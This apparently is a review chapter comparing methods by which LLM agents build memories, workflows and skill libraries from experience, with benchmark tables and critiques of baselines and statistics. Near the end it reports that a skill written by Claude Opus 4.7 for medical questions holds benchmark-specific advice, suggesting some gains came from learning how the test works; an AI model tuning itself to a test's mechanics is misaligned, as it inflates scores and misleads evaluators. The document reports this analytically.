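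### ReasoningBank

ReasoningBank avoids rewriting by only adding to its store. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe a cycle that starts with an empty memory:

1. The scaffold finds past tasks similar to the new one and adds their lessons to the agent's system instruction.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. A language model reads the trajectory and judges whether the attempt succeeded, without a reference answer.
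4. The model writes several lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. Successes yield strategies and failures yield warnings.
5. The scaffold adds the lessons to the store without merging or deleting any.

Ouyang and colleagues compared this with an agent that had no memory, with Agent Workflow Memory, and with Synapse, which retrieves past trajectories. The first three rows below cover WebArena without its map tasks. The last two cover SWE-Bench-Verified, where the agent resolves reported issues in code repositories.

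| Benchmark and model | No memory | Synapse (trajectories) | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank | Gain over no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% | 8.3 points |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% | 7.2 points |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% | 4.6 points |
| SWE-Bench-Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 35.4% | not tested | 38.8% | 4.6 points |
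| SWE-Bench-Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 53.4% | not tested | 57.4% | 3.4 points |

Written lessons did much better here than raw records, which never added more than 1.6 points. In ExpeL's ALFWorld experiment, the records had been more useful. Ouyang and colleagues argue that raw trajectories are often too long and noisy to apply to a new request. Attempts at WebArena tasks are longer and messier than attempts at ALFWorld's household tasks, which take place in a text simulation. Adding failures to Synapse, which stores only successes, raised its score by only 1.1 points on WebArena's shopping tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

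On the same shopping tasks, the agent scored 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% when it also learned from failures, so most of the gain came from successes. Without memory, taking the best of five attempts at each task raised the score only to 42.2%. The lessons therefore helped more than repetition alone, a comparison that tests of Reflexion often lacked.

The agent's judge labelled 72.7% of the shopping attempts correctly. When some of the correct labels were flipped to simulate judges of different quality, success rates were similar for judges between 70% and 90% accurate, and highest when every label was correct. A lesson can be sound even if the label is wrong, for example when it describes where to find the order history on a website.

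The evidence for transfer between different websites is weaker than the evidence for the main results. Ouyang and colleagues highlight WebArena tasks that span several sites, where ReasoningBank beat the best rival by 4.6 points on average. The reported percentages imply only 29 such tasks. ReasoningBank solved one more of them than the agent without memory when using Flash, two more with Pro and one more with Claude. On Mind2Web, the share of correct steps on websites from unfamiliar domains rose from 31.9% to 36.6% with Flash and from 35.0% to 38.1% with Pro, but the agent still completed fewer than 2% of those tasks without an error.

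In all of these main results, the memory grew throughout the test, so they do not show whether a frozen copy would have done as well. The averages may also understate how useful the later memory was, because the memory started empty. Chen and colleagues have since retested ReasoningBank with repeated runs.

### Agentic Context Engineering

Zhang and colleagues designed their method, ACE, to prevent context collapse. It stores notes as a list of separate entries, which they call a playbook. Each entry contains a strategy, a fact about the domain or a common mistake, along with counts of how often the agent found the entry helpful or harmful.

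After an attempt, one model call reads the trajectory and draws out lessons, and a second turns them into a few proposed entries. Ordinary code then adds these to the playbook, updates the counts and removes near-duplicates. Because no model rewrites the full playbook, a single bad update cannot erase it. The same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, performed the tasks and wrote the lessons, so the gains do not come from a stronger model writing the lessons, as some of ExpeL's may have.

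Zhang and colleagues tested three versions of the playbook on AppWorld. One was built from practice tasks, with up to five passes over them, and then frozen. The other two grew during the test, one starting from nothing and the other from a playbook written in practice. This is the most direct comparison between frozen and changing notes in this group of studies.

| Method | Reference answers available | Task completion, normal set | Task completion, harder set | Average score |
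|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | | 63.7% | 41.5% | 42.4% |
| ACE, frozen after practice | Yes | 76.2% | 57.3% | 59.4% |
| ACE, frozen after practice | No | 75.0% | 54.4% | 57.2% |
| ACE, updated during the test from nothing | No | 67.9% | 61.4% | 56.1% |
| ACE, practice and then further updates | No | 69.6% | 66.0% | 59.5% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, updated during the test | No | 65.5% | 52.3% | 51.9% |

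A frozen playbook built without reference answers raised the average score by 14.8 points. The gain was 17.1 points when the agent also kept updating the playbook, only 2.3 more. But compared with the frozen playbook, continued updates lowered task completion by 5.4 points on the normal test set and raised it by 11.6 on the harder one. This may be because the practice tasks were more like the normal set, which left the agent more to learn from the harder one. The researchers ran the test tasks in only one shuffled order, and an agent that learns as it goes might score differently in another.

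The 10.6% in the abstract is smaller than these gains because it is ACE's average lead, in percentage points, over three other methods. One of them, GEPA, tends to keep its prompts short and improved the average by 4.0 points. A simpler version of ACE, with one pass over the practice tasks and no separate step for drawing out lessons, still gained 12.7 points, so most of the improvement came from collecting detailed notes as separate entries.

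A long playbook makes every prompt longer, but costs need not rise in proportion. In a test with GPT-5.1, the provider could reuse earlier processing for 91.8% of the input tokens, which cut the input bill by 82.6%. Building the playbook also took fewer attempts at practice tasks, 357 compared with 1,434 for GEPA.

### When the feedback is poor

On AppWorld, ACE performed almost as well without reference answers as with them because the agent could see whether its code ran or produced an error. Zhang and colleagues also tested two financial tasks that provide less of this feedback. In FiNER, the model assigns one of 139 labels to items in company filings, and in Formula it works out numerical answers from financial concepts. Neither task requires acting in an environment, so the results apply to written notes more generally.

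| Method | Reference answers available | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | | 70.7% | 67.5% |
| ACE, frozen after practice | Yes | 78.3% | 85.5% |
| ACE, frozen after practice | No | 71.1% | 83.0% |
| ACE, updated during the test | Yes | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| ACE, updated during the test | No | 67.3% | 78.5% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, updated during the test | Yes | 74.2% | 69.5% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, updated during the test | No | 68.3% | 62.5% |

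On FiNER, both methods fell below the baseline when they updated their notes without reference answers. A model that picks the wrong label gets little sign of the error and may record it as a lesson. But on Formula, ACE gained at least 9 points in every version.

The frozen playbooks also did better than the changing ones on both tasks, with or without reference answers. This is partly because the changing playbooks started empty, while the frozen ones had been built through repeated practice. Still, the agent again made a large gain without writing during use. Zhang and colleagues add that detailed notes are not always worthwhile. They expect short instructions to be enough for HotpotQA, and a single reusable rule may be enough for a puzzle with a fixed strategy.

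### Rewriting the memory from time to time

A memory that only grows will collect duplicates and outdated advice, while one that a model rewrites after every task may collapse. *Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise. One model adds notes after each task, and at intervals a second model reviews the new or recently used notes and replaces them with a smaller set. The second model can consult the original trajectories before replacing the notes, and it leaves all other notes unchanged.

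The agent succeeded on 41.1% of tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulation of simple science experiments. This was 7 points above the best competing method, with a memory one-twelfth the size. The method also scored higher than competing methods on ALFWorld (60.2%) and WebArena (52.3%), although the researchers had trained the reviewing model only on ScienceWorld. They report improvements in a second setting, where the model rewrote an existing memory once.

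The acting model's weights stayed the same, but the researchers trained the reviewing model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its notes helped the agent succeed. The results therefore don't show what an agent with fixed weights can do alone. They are still evidence that notes can be maintained well with only occasional updates, which would leave time for a person to inspect each new version.

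### New tasks and repeated tasks on AppWorld

*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, an IBM study by Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), measured how much lessons help on new tasks separately from how much they help on the tasks they came from. GPT-4.1 acted as the agent and also wrote short tips from its own trajectories. It wrote strategy tips from clean successes, tips for handling a repeated error from runs that had recovered from it, and efficiency tips from successes that took too many steps, such as emptying a shopping cart with one command instead of removing items one by one.

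In the main version, the model divides each trajectory into parts, such as logging in or retrieving a list, and writes tips for each part. A tip about logging in to a music app can then help with a payment app. The scaffold merges similar tips. Before each new task, a language model selects up to five for the agent's prompt.

| Tasks | Task completion, before and after | Gain in points | Scenario completion, before and after | Gain in points |
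|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 69.6% → 73.2% | 3.6 | 50.0% → 64.3% | 14.3 |
| Repeated tasks, training set | 86.7% → 91.1% | 4.4 | 73.3% → 83.3% | 10.0 |
| Repeated tasks, development set | 77.2% → 89.5% | 12.3 | 47.4% → 73.7% | 26.3 |

The gain in task completion on the development set was more than three times the gain on new tasks, which shows how much a test on repeated tasks can overstate a method's benefit. On the training set, the tips made little difference, partly because the agent already did well without them. Its success rate on the easiest training tasks fell from 100% to 94.4%, perhaps because the tips distracted it.

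On new tasks, the agent's consistency improved more than its capability. The percentages are of 168 tasks and 56 scenarios, so the agent completed six more tasks and eight more scenarios. For the hardest scenarios, Fang and colleagues report a 149% relative increase in completion, which means the agent completed 10 of 21 instead of four. The 3.6-point gain in task completion is about as large as the standard error of either score, so it could be due to chance.

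ACE gained 11.3 points in task completion on the same normal test set with a frozen playbook and no reference answers. It started from a lower baseline with a different model, gave the agent a detailed playbook instead of a handful of tips, and went through the practice tasks up to five times. Any of these could explain the difference.

Results also depended on how the scaffold chose the tips. In another version, the model wrote tips about whole tasks, and the scaffold retrieved those from similar tasks. This raised task completion to 72.0% with a strict similarity threshold and 70.2% with a looser one. When the scaffold used the looser threshold and a limit of three matching tasks, completion fell to 66.7%, below that of the agent with no memory. The researchers compared these settings on the test tasks, so the best score probably overstates what a developer could expect after choosing a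 setting in advance.

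## How much do workflows drawn from past web tasks add?

ExpeL and ReasoningBank mostly store advice, whereas a workflow is more like a recipe that the agent follows with new details filled in. Workflows suit web tasks because many begin the same way, with a search, a login or a visit to a list of orders. Wang and colleagues built Agent Workflow Memory on this observation in 2024, and also tested a version in which no model writes anything.

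### How the agent builds its workflows

On WebArena, the agent works through the tasks of one website at a time and keeps a separate memory for each site. After every task, the scaffold runs through the same steps:

1. A language model judges whether the attempt succeeded. Failed attempts add nothing to memory.
2. After a success, a model reads the trajectory and extracts sub-routines of at least two steps that other tasks are likely to need.
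3. It replaces the details of the task with placeholders.
4. The scaffold adds the new workflows to the memory, which the agent reads on the next task.

A workflow starts with a sentence on its purpose, followed by a series of steps. Each step describes the state of the page, gives the reasoning for the next action and names that action. In one example, a user asks who placed order 0130. The agent opens the list of orders, scrolls to that number and reports the customer's name. The resulting workflow describes how to find any order by its number.

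Later workflows can extend earlier ones. On the map site, the agent first had to show a place on the map. It typed the name into the search box and clicked the search button, and the model stored these two actions as "find a place by its name". In a later task, the agent had to find a place's zip code. It repeated the two stored actions, read the zip code in the search results and sent it to the user. The model then stored the longer sequence as a new workflow, "get the zip code of a place".

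The model doesn't always remove every detail. In the map example, the workflow still refers to the search box as element 145 and the button as element 147, the numbers the browser software gave them on that page. Such a workflow depends on the page keeping the same numbering, which is a safe assumption on a simulated website but much less safe on a real one.

The agent had about seven workflows in memory for a typical WebArena task and used them on 94% of tasks. According to Wang and colleagues, judging attempts and writing workflows used about 3,600 tokens per task, on top of the 33,700 the agent used to act. This 10.8% overhead excludes the text that the workflows add to each prompt.

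The judge comes from *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It receives the user's request, the agent's actions and the final state of the screen. The paper tested four versions, which agreed with WebArena's own check on 68% to 82% of attempts, so some failed attempts will pass as successes. Suppose an agent completes 30 of 100 tasks, and the judge classifies 80% of the successes and 80% of the failures correctly. It would accept 24 successes and 14 failures, so more than a third of the trajectories used to write new workflows would be faulty. The damage may be smaller than this suggests, since an attempt that fails at the last step can still contain a sound way to search for a product.

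### Results on WebArena

Wang and colleagues mainly compared their agent with the best published agent that used no human-written guidance for these websites. That agent came from *WorkArena* (2024), which introduced BrowserGym, a software framework for web agents that Wang and colleagues also used. They compared their agent with two others as well. One, from *SteP* (Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues, 2023), relies on 14 sets of instructions that people wrote for particular kinds of sub-task, such as searching a list. The other uses Pan and colleagues' judge to decide when to reflect and retry, as in Reflexion.

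The last column of the table covers a smaller set of tasks, with one task from each of WebArena's templates.

| Agent | Model | All tasks | One task per template |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserGym, published score | GPT-4o | 23.5% | not reported |
| BrowserGym, new run with page outlines only | GPT-4 or GPT-4o | 15.0% (doubtful) | 20.5% |
| Reflexion-style retries | GPT-4 | 20.2% | 23.2% |
| SteP, 14 human-written policies | GPT-4 Turbo | 33.0% | 32.1% |
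| Agent Workflow Memory | GPT-4 or GPT-4o | 35.5% | 33.2% |

The 12-point gain over the published BrowserGym score is too large to be due to chance, but it is unclear which model the agent with workflows used. In the 2024 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues name a GPT-4 model from June 2023. In the 2025 conference version, they report identical results but name GPT-4o, which was also used for the BrowserGym score. The comparison is reasonably fair if both agents used GPT-4o, but if the earlier version is right, the agent with workflows did better despite using an older model.

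The lead over SteP is much weaker evidence. It is 2.5 points, or 2.0 using the 33.5% that Sodhi and colleagues give in their summary, and chance alone could explain it. The two agents may also have used different models. Still, the result suggests that an agent using workflows drawn from past tasks could roughly match one using hand-written instructions. The agent with workflows did better than SteP on map tasks (43.3% vs. 30.0%) but worse on forum tasks (50.9% vs. 59.0%).

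The 15.0% in the second row is too low to use as a baseline. Wang and colleagues got it by restricting the BrowserGym agent to page outlines, believing that the published version had also read the page code. But *WorkArena* reports that the published agent used only the outline on WebArena, because the page code was too long. With the same model, the new run should have scored close to 23.5%.

The total also conflicts with the site scores in the same row, which are 17.2%, 14.8%, 20.2%, 19.0% and 25.5%, a simple average of 19.3%. The total could be 15.0% only if almost every task came from the site with the lowest score, but WebArena's tasks are spread much more evenly. The 20.5-point gain over this baseline is therefore unreliable, and the 12-point gain over the published score is the better estimate.

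The agent learned quickly on the map site, where its running success rate rose over the first 40 or so tasks and then levelled off. It averaged 5.9 steps per task, compared with 7.9 for the new BrowserGym run.

These results all come from a test that ran the tasks in the benchmark's original order, and *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that studies of this kind have nearly always reported a single run. Later re-tests have been less favourable. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), for example, Agent Workflow Memory lowered Gemini 3 Flash's success rate on shopping tasks from 47.8% to 41.2%.

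### Tasks without a shared template

WebArena's designers produced many of its tasks by filling in templates. Several tasks might all ask for a zip code, for example, and differ only in the place they name. An agent that has solved one of them has in effect been shown how to solve the rest, so a high score could come from repeating nearly the same task.

To test this, Wang and colleagues ran the agent on 197 tasks, one picked at random from each template, so that no workflow in its memory could come from a task with the same template. The agent succeeded on 33.2% of them, compared with 20.5% for BrowserGym with page outlines. Here the baseline's total does match the average of its site scores, weighted by number of tasks.

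The gain of 12.7 points is about as large as the 12 points on the full benchmark, though the baselines came from different runs. The agent's score was only 2.3 points lower than on the full set. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from procedures shared by different tasks on a site, as in the zip code example. With 197 tasks, each score has a standard error of about three points, so there is clearly a gain, but its exact size is uncertain. The tasks came from the same five websites, so the result shows transfer between tasks but not between sites.

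### Fixed and continuing workflows on Mind2Web

With Mind2Web, the researchers could test transfer between sites. Mind2Web also has a training set, which WebArena lacks, so they could compare a fixed mode, in which the workflow memory is written before the test and doesn't change, with a continuing mode, in which the memory starts empty and grows during the test.

The model wrote the fixed workflows from the training set's annotated examples, in which people had recorded the correct actions. In the continuing mode, the workflows came from the agent's own predicted actions, including wrong ones. Comparing the two modes therefore also means comparing human demonstrations with the agent's own attempts.

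The table gives the share of steps the agent got right with GPT-4. The baseline is MindAct, the agent that *Mind2Web* (2023) introduced along with the benchmark.

| Test tasks | MindAct | Fixed workflows | Continuing workflows | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks on familiar sites | 36.2% | 45.1% | 43.6% | 44.5% |
| New sites in familiar domains | 30.1% | 33.7% | 33.9% | 33.3% |
| New domains | 26.4% (18.6% in the 2024 version) | 32.6% | 35.5% | 34.1% |

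On familiar sites, the fixed workflows did slightly better because good demonstrations of similar tasks were available. In new domains, the continuing workflows led by 2.9 points. Part of that lead arose because the training set had nothing for these domains, so in fixed mode the scaffold gave the agent workflows chosen at random from all the other domains. Combining the two kinds was no better than using the better one alone. Wang and colleagues suspect that the fixed workflows made the continuing ones worse.

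The 2024 version had one wrong baseline. It listed MindAct's score in new domains as 18.6%, which implied gains of 14.0 points for fixed workflows and 16.9 for continuing ones. But *Mind2Web* reports 18.6% for MindAct with GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, and 26.4% with GPT-4, so the correct gains are 6.2 and 9.1 points. Wang and colleagues used the right figure in the main results of their 2025 version, but its abstract still has the old gain of 14.0 points and the claim that the advantage grows as test tasks become less like the training tasks. With the right baseline, fixed workflows gained most on familiar sites, and the gains from continuing workflows didn't rise steadily either (7.4, 3.8 and 9.1 points across the three kinds of test).

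The baseline is also imprecise because the benchmark's designers, to save money, ran GPT-4 on only 50 tasks of each kind. The full test sets contain 252, 177 and 912 tasks.

Mind2Web supplies the correct earlier actions at each step, so the agent never has to recover from its own mistakes. Even so, it rarely got every step of a task right. On familiar sites, it completed 2.0% of tasks without workflows, 4.8% with fixed workflows and 4.0% with continuing ones. In new domains, the rates were 2.0%, 0.7% and 1.7%, so workflows brought no visible gain. The baseline of one completed task in 50 is too low to show a loss.

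Workflows mainly helped the agent find the right element on the page. On familiar sites, it chose the correct element 50.6% of the time with fixed workflows, compared with 41.6% for MindAct. It scored slightly lower than MindAct on what to do with the element, at 57.3 out of 100 compared with 60.6. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent sometimes followed a workflow when the page required a different action.

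### Workflows that no model writes

A model that turns trajectories into workflows selects the useful parts and rewrites them in general terms. Wang and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing the model with a fixed program.

The program groups trajectories by their sequence of action types, such as click, click, type, and keeps one at random from each group. On WebArena it also keeps only one trajectory per task template. It then deletes any step that the browser could not have carried out, such as a click with an invalid element number. It stores the remaining steps in memory as a workflow, without replacing their original details with placeholders. These workflows are close to raw records, because the program only filters what the agent or a human demonstrator did.

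| Measure | No workflows | Workflows from the program | Workflows from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, tasks completed | 23.5% | 35.6% | 35.5% |
| WebArena, steps per task | 7.9 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Mind2Web, familiar sites, correct steps | 36.2% | 43.4% | 45.1% |
| Mind2Web, familiar sites, whole tasks | 2.0% | 2.0% | 4.8% |

On WebArena, the program did as well as the model, though the model used a fraction of a step less per task. On Mind2Web, the program kept about four-fifths of the model's gain in correct steps (7.2 of 8.9 percentage points). It kept none of the gain in whole tasks completed, but that gain was only about seven of 252 tasks, from about five (2.0%) to about 12 (4.8%).

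This result is encouraging for a ban on self-written guidance that still permits raw records, but the program had some help. It had information about which WebArena tasks shared a template, which an agent at work would not have. On Mind2Web, it drew on human demonstrations. ReasoningBank later reported that, with newer models, stored trajectories added little on WebArena, and model-written workflows did not add much either.

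The Mind2Web results with GPT-3.5 also help separate the effect of showing an agent past records from the effect of writing workflows based on them. MindAct got 17.4% of steps right. Synapse, which shows the agent similar past trajectories, got 30.6%, and Agent Workflow Memory got 34.6%. Wang and colleagues built their agent on Synapse and replaced its trajectories with workflows, so the four-point difference between these two is the best estimate of what the workflows added. The other 13.2 points came with Synapse's trajectories and its different prompt format. Synapse wasn't run with GPT-4, so some of Agent Workflow Memory's 8.9-point gain over MindAct with that model may also be due to the format.

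### Text, code and new actions

The form of a workflow made little difference. When a model turned the coded actions into plain sentences, such as an instruction to click the submit button, the share of correct steps on Mind2Web went from 45.1% to 45.4%. Adding page code to the descriptions made the results slightly worse with GPT-3.5, perhaps because the shortened code lacked the correct element 47% of the time.

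A larger change was to turn each workflow into a command the agent could call, so that a single call to "log in" would fill in the name and password and press the button. With these commands, the agent got 46.4% of steps right, up from 45.1%, but completed 3.6% of whole tasks, down from 4.8%. It called the commands in only 18.5% of tasks.

A fixed sequence also can't respond to what happens halfway through. When a traveller types "New York" into a flight-booking form, the site may offer a list of nearby airports. An agent that reads the workflow as text can choose from the list, while an agent that runs all the steps with one command has to choose before the list appears.

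## What do agents gain from building a library of skills out of experience?

When Agent Workflow Memory turned its workflows into callable commands, the agent seldom used them. Other agents are built around such commands. They write a program for each procedure they learn, store it in a library and call it on later tasks, sometimes as part of a longer program. The best-known early example is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft them into better and better tools.

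### Voyager

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, used the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The agent chooses its own tasks and learns from them in a cycle:

1. GPT-4 proposes the next task. Its prompt states the overall aim, which is to discover as many different things as possible, and describes the agent's possessions, its surroundings, and its past successes and failures. The researchers call this the automatic curriculum. An agent in a desert, for instance, should learn to harvest sand and cactus before it looks for iron.
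2. The scaffold compares a rough plan for the task with the descriptions of all stored programs, and adds the five closest programs to the prompt.
3. GPT-4 writes a new program and the scaffold runs it in the game. GPT-4 then revises the program using error messages and reports from the game, such as a report that the agent needs two more planks to make sticks.
4. A separate GPT-4 prompt checks whether the agent has completed the task and, if not, suggests what to do.
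5. If the check succeeds, the scaffold stores the program. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

Over 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the best competing agent. It also travelled 2.3 times as far and made its first wooden tool 15.3 times as fast. The competing agents were ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT, a popular program that splits a goal into smaller ones. The researchers had to adapt all three to Minecraft themselves, and only AutoGPT of the three made any tools.

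They also ran Voyager without its library. The table shows the average number of rounds each agent needed, over three runs.

| First tool made of | AutoGPT | Voyager without the library | Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 92 | 7 | 6 |
| Stone | 94 | 9 | 11 |
| Iron | 135 | 29 | 21 |
| Diamond | never | never | 102, in one run of three |

The skill library added little to Voyager's headline speed advantage over AutoGPT, since Voyager would still have been 13 times as fast without it. The library helped more with the later tools, and without it the agent's discoveries levelled off. Replacing Voyager's curriculum with random tasks cut the number of items found by 93%, and removing its self-check cut the number by 73%.

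In a better test of the library, Voyager started in a new world with no possessions and had to complete four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. It succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 but needed more rounds, for example 30 instead of 18 to make a golden sword. AutoGPT had no successes on its own and four with Voyager's library.

This test also shows why progress in Minecraft does not translate into success rates elsewhere. The library saved between a fifth and a half of the rounds but added only one success in 12. Unlike a speed ratio, a success rate cannot exceed 100%. Minecraft also suits a skill library unusually well because players need simpler tools to make better ones, so a program for making a wooden pickaxe is almost certain to be useful later. Few office or shopping tasks build on one another so directly.

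### Web agents that write programs

Two groups applied the idea to websites in 2025. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Agent Skill Induction. Like Agent Workflow Memory, it learns skills while working through WebArena's tasks, but it writes them as Python functions, which the agent can then use as actions alongside clicking and typing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed the tasks, judged the attempts and wrote the functions.

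The scaffold tests each function before storing it. In one task, which involved counting the reviews that contained the word "satisfied", the agent wrote one function to open the reviews page and another to search it. The model then rewrote the original trajectory to use these functions, and the scaffold cut off everything after the last function call. Without the cut, the trajectory would have ended by sending the original answer, "2", which would have been correct even if the functions had done nothing. The agent had to finish the task again from that point. The scaffold stored the functions only if the judge accepted the result, the agent had called at least one of them, and every call had changed the page. New programs passed 15.6% of the time, whereas Agent Workflow Memory, which has no such test, added workflows 31.4% of the time.

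In *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), the agent practised before it saw any test tasks. GPT-4o explored each website for 160 rounds, and in each round it either tried a skill it had proposed or tested an existing one. On a medical website, for example, it learned to identify a pill from its colour and imprint. When a judge model accepted an attempt, GPT-4o turned the steps into a function. The scaffold ran the function, with made-up inputs where necessary, and GPT-4o corrected any errors.

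| Method and test | Acting model | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Skill Induction, WebArena | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.7% | 40.4% | 7.7 |
| SkillWeaver, WebArena | GPT-4o | 22.6% | 29.8% | 7.2 |
| SkillWeaver, WebArena, skills by GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | 9.2% | 14.1% | 4.9 |
| SkillWeaver, four live websites | GPT-4o | 40.2% | 56.2% | 16.0 |

Agent Skill Induction raised the success rate from 32.7% without skills to 40.4%, a gain of 7.7 points, which its abstract reports as a relative gain of 23.5%. With the same model, Agent Workflow Memory reached 36.3%, so skills stored as programs beat workflows stored as text by 4.1 points. That lead is less certain than the gain over no skills. SkillWeaver's gain on live websites was measured on only 57 tasks and amounts to about nine more tasks completed.

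Much of the advantage of programs over text seems to come from testing them. On WebArena's shopping site, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues rewrote functions that had passed the test as text and put them in the agent's memory. The agent then succeeded on 39.0% of tasks, compared with 40.1% when it could call the functions directly. It scored 32.6% with untested text workflows in this experiment, and 34.8% in the main results. Testing therefore accounts for roughly four to six points, and running the skill as code for about one.

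Programs had a larger advantage on tasks that repeat a procedure, such as adding five products to a shopping cart. On average, the agent completed 80% of the required parts with programs, 59% with text workflows and 41% with neither. The researchers wrote these tasks to show what programs do well, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary requests.

They also took skills learned on WebArena's simulated sites and tried them on Target, Reddit and Google Maps, with ten tasks for each. Average success rose from 61% to 87% with programs and to 79% with text workflows. Some programs no longer worked. One function for sorting products, for example, relied on a drop-down menu where Target uses a sidebar, but the agent usually noticed the mismatch and avoided the function. In this small test, letting the agent revise its programs on the new sites did not raise success above the 87% reached with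 a fixed library.

### Can one model use another's skills?

GPT-4o mini gained 4.9 points from skills written by GPT-4o. That was less than GPT-4o gained, and GPT-4o mini still scored far below what GPT-4o achieved without skills. Zheng and colleagues give GPT-4o mini's relative improvement as 54.3% in their abstract and 45% in their results table, while the success rates imply 53%. Both models sometimes overlooked a suitable function or supplied the wrong input. The experiment did not test GPT-4o mini with a library it wrote itself, so the results do not show how much it mattered that a stronger model wrote the skills.

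*SEAR* (2026) reports this comparison for a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a robotics experiment. The model succeeded on 46.9% of 105 tasks without a library and on 42.4% with one it had written. It reached 60.6% with a library written by Anthropic's Opus and 55.7% with one by Kimi K3. The model could clearly use good skills but did not write them itself, so its ability to do the tasks was a poor guide to the quality of its library.

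### Skills written before and after a run

An agent with a skill file might do better because it learned from its attempts, or just because it wrote down a procedure. Peng, Yin and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *EvoClawBench* by having agents write skills at different times. Their 100 tasks include converting configuration files and extracting data from documents, and most contain several similar sub-problems.

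In the first condition, the agent did the task without skills. In the second, it read the task, wrote skills for it, and did the task in a fresh workspace. In the third, it attempted the task, received its grade and a summary of the attempt, wrote skills based on them, and started again in a fresh workspace. Agents could read their skills during the final attempt but were not allowed to change them.

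The table shows average scores with nanobot, one of two scaffolds that the researchers used. It includes one extra task that checks the setup.

| Model | No skills | Skills written before | Skills written after a run | Number of skills, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 101 / 100 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 91.0% | 92.9% | 94.5% | 99 / 99 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.7% | 87.4% | 89.8% | 100 / 82 |
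| Qwen3.6-Plus | 56.5% | 59.9% | 54.3% | 70 / 39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77.8% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 27 / 0 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote no skills after its first run, yet its score fell from 77.8% to 1.0%. A fault in the workflow is a more likely cause, so the drop is probably not evidence about skills. For the other four models, skills written beforehand raised the average score by 1.2 points, and skills written after a run raised it by 0.6. Experience helped MiniMax-M2.7 and GPT-5.4 mini, but Qwen3.6-Plus scored 5.6 points lower with skills based on its own run than with skills written in advance.

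With the other scaffold, OpenClaw, no model reached 20% in any condition. In a separate test of 12 tasks, GPT-5.4 mini scored 81.0% with OpenClaw and no skills, compared with 19.1% on the full set. OpenClaw therefore seems to have failed on most of the other tasks, which makes its results hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also fell to nearly zero with OpenClaw after writing no skills.

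Peng and colleagues ran each task only once per condition, and a small control experiment shows how much results can vary. On four tasks, GPT-5.4 mini scored 54.2% without skills, 58.3% with skills written beforehand and 74.1% with an empty skill file. An empty file contains no advice, so the 20-point rise over the score without skills must come from chance or something else in the setup, such as the different prompt. Differences of a few points in the main table could easily have the same causes.

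For the models with reported figures, writing and using skills took between 2.5 and 4.8 times as many tokens as attempting the tasks directly. On the 12-task set, the cost rose from $1.26 without skills to $3.75 with skills written beforehand and $4.13 with skills written after a run, while scores fell slightly. Reusing the skills would not have recovered the added cost, because attempts with skills were no cheaper than those without. They were somewhat faster, however, and would have saved enough time to make up for the writing after 14 uses for skills written beforehand and nine for skills written after a run.

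The skills brought no clear benefit, even though the agents repeated the same task with the same files, which should favour learning from experience. However, GPT-5.4 had almost no room to improve, and the results don't show whether the skills would help with other tasks.

### One hundred tasks in sequence

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether skills help with later, different tasks. It has 100 tasks in each of five fields, arranged from easy to hard so that later tasks can draw on earlier ones. In finance, for example, the agent first finds figures in tables and later calculates growth rates and a company's cost of capital.

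In the independent condition, the agent began each task with no history or skills from earlier tasks. In the sequential condition, it worked through all 100 tasks, received feedback from the evaluator after each, and could create or revise skills for the next. The table gives the sequential score minus the independent score, both out of 100. Some tasks allow partial credit, so the scores are not strictly success rates.

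| Field | GPT-4o | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | −0.6 | +4.4 | +3.9 |
| Finance | +5.0 | +6.0 | +2.8 |
| Healthcare | +12.7 | +23.5 | +20.9 |
| Office work | +7.7 | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| Mathematics | +10.0 | +7.5 | −0.8 |
| Average gain | +7.0 | +8.4 | +6.1 |
| Average independent score | 21.0 | 55.7 | 55.2 |

Scores rose in 13 of 15 combinations, by 7.1 points on average. The gains were by far the largest in healthcare, where GPT-5.3-Codex's score on questions with a single correct answer rose from 32% to 86%. Some of the improvement may come from learning how the test works. One skill that Opus 4.7 wrote for medical questions begins with advice that is useful for this benchmark but unrelated to medicine: save the output file before doing anything else, because some turns end early.

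### Do stronger models benefit more reliably?

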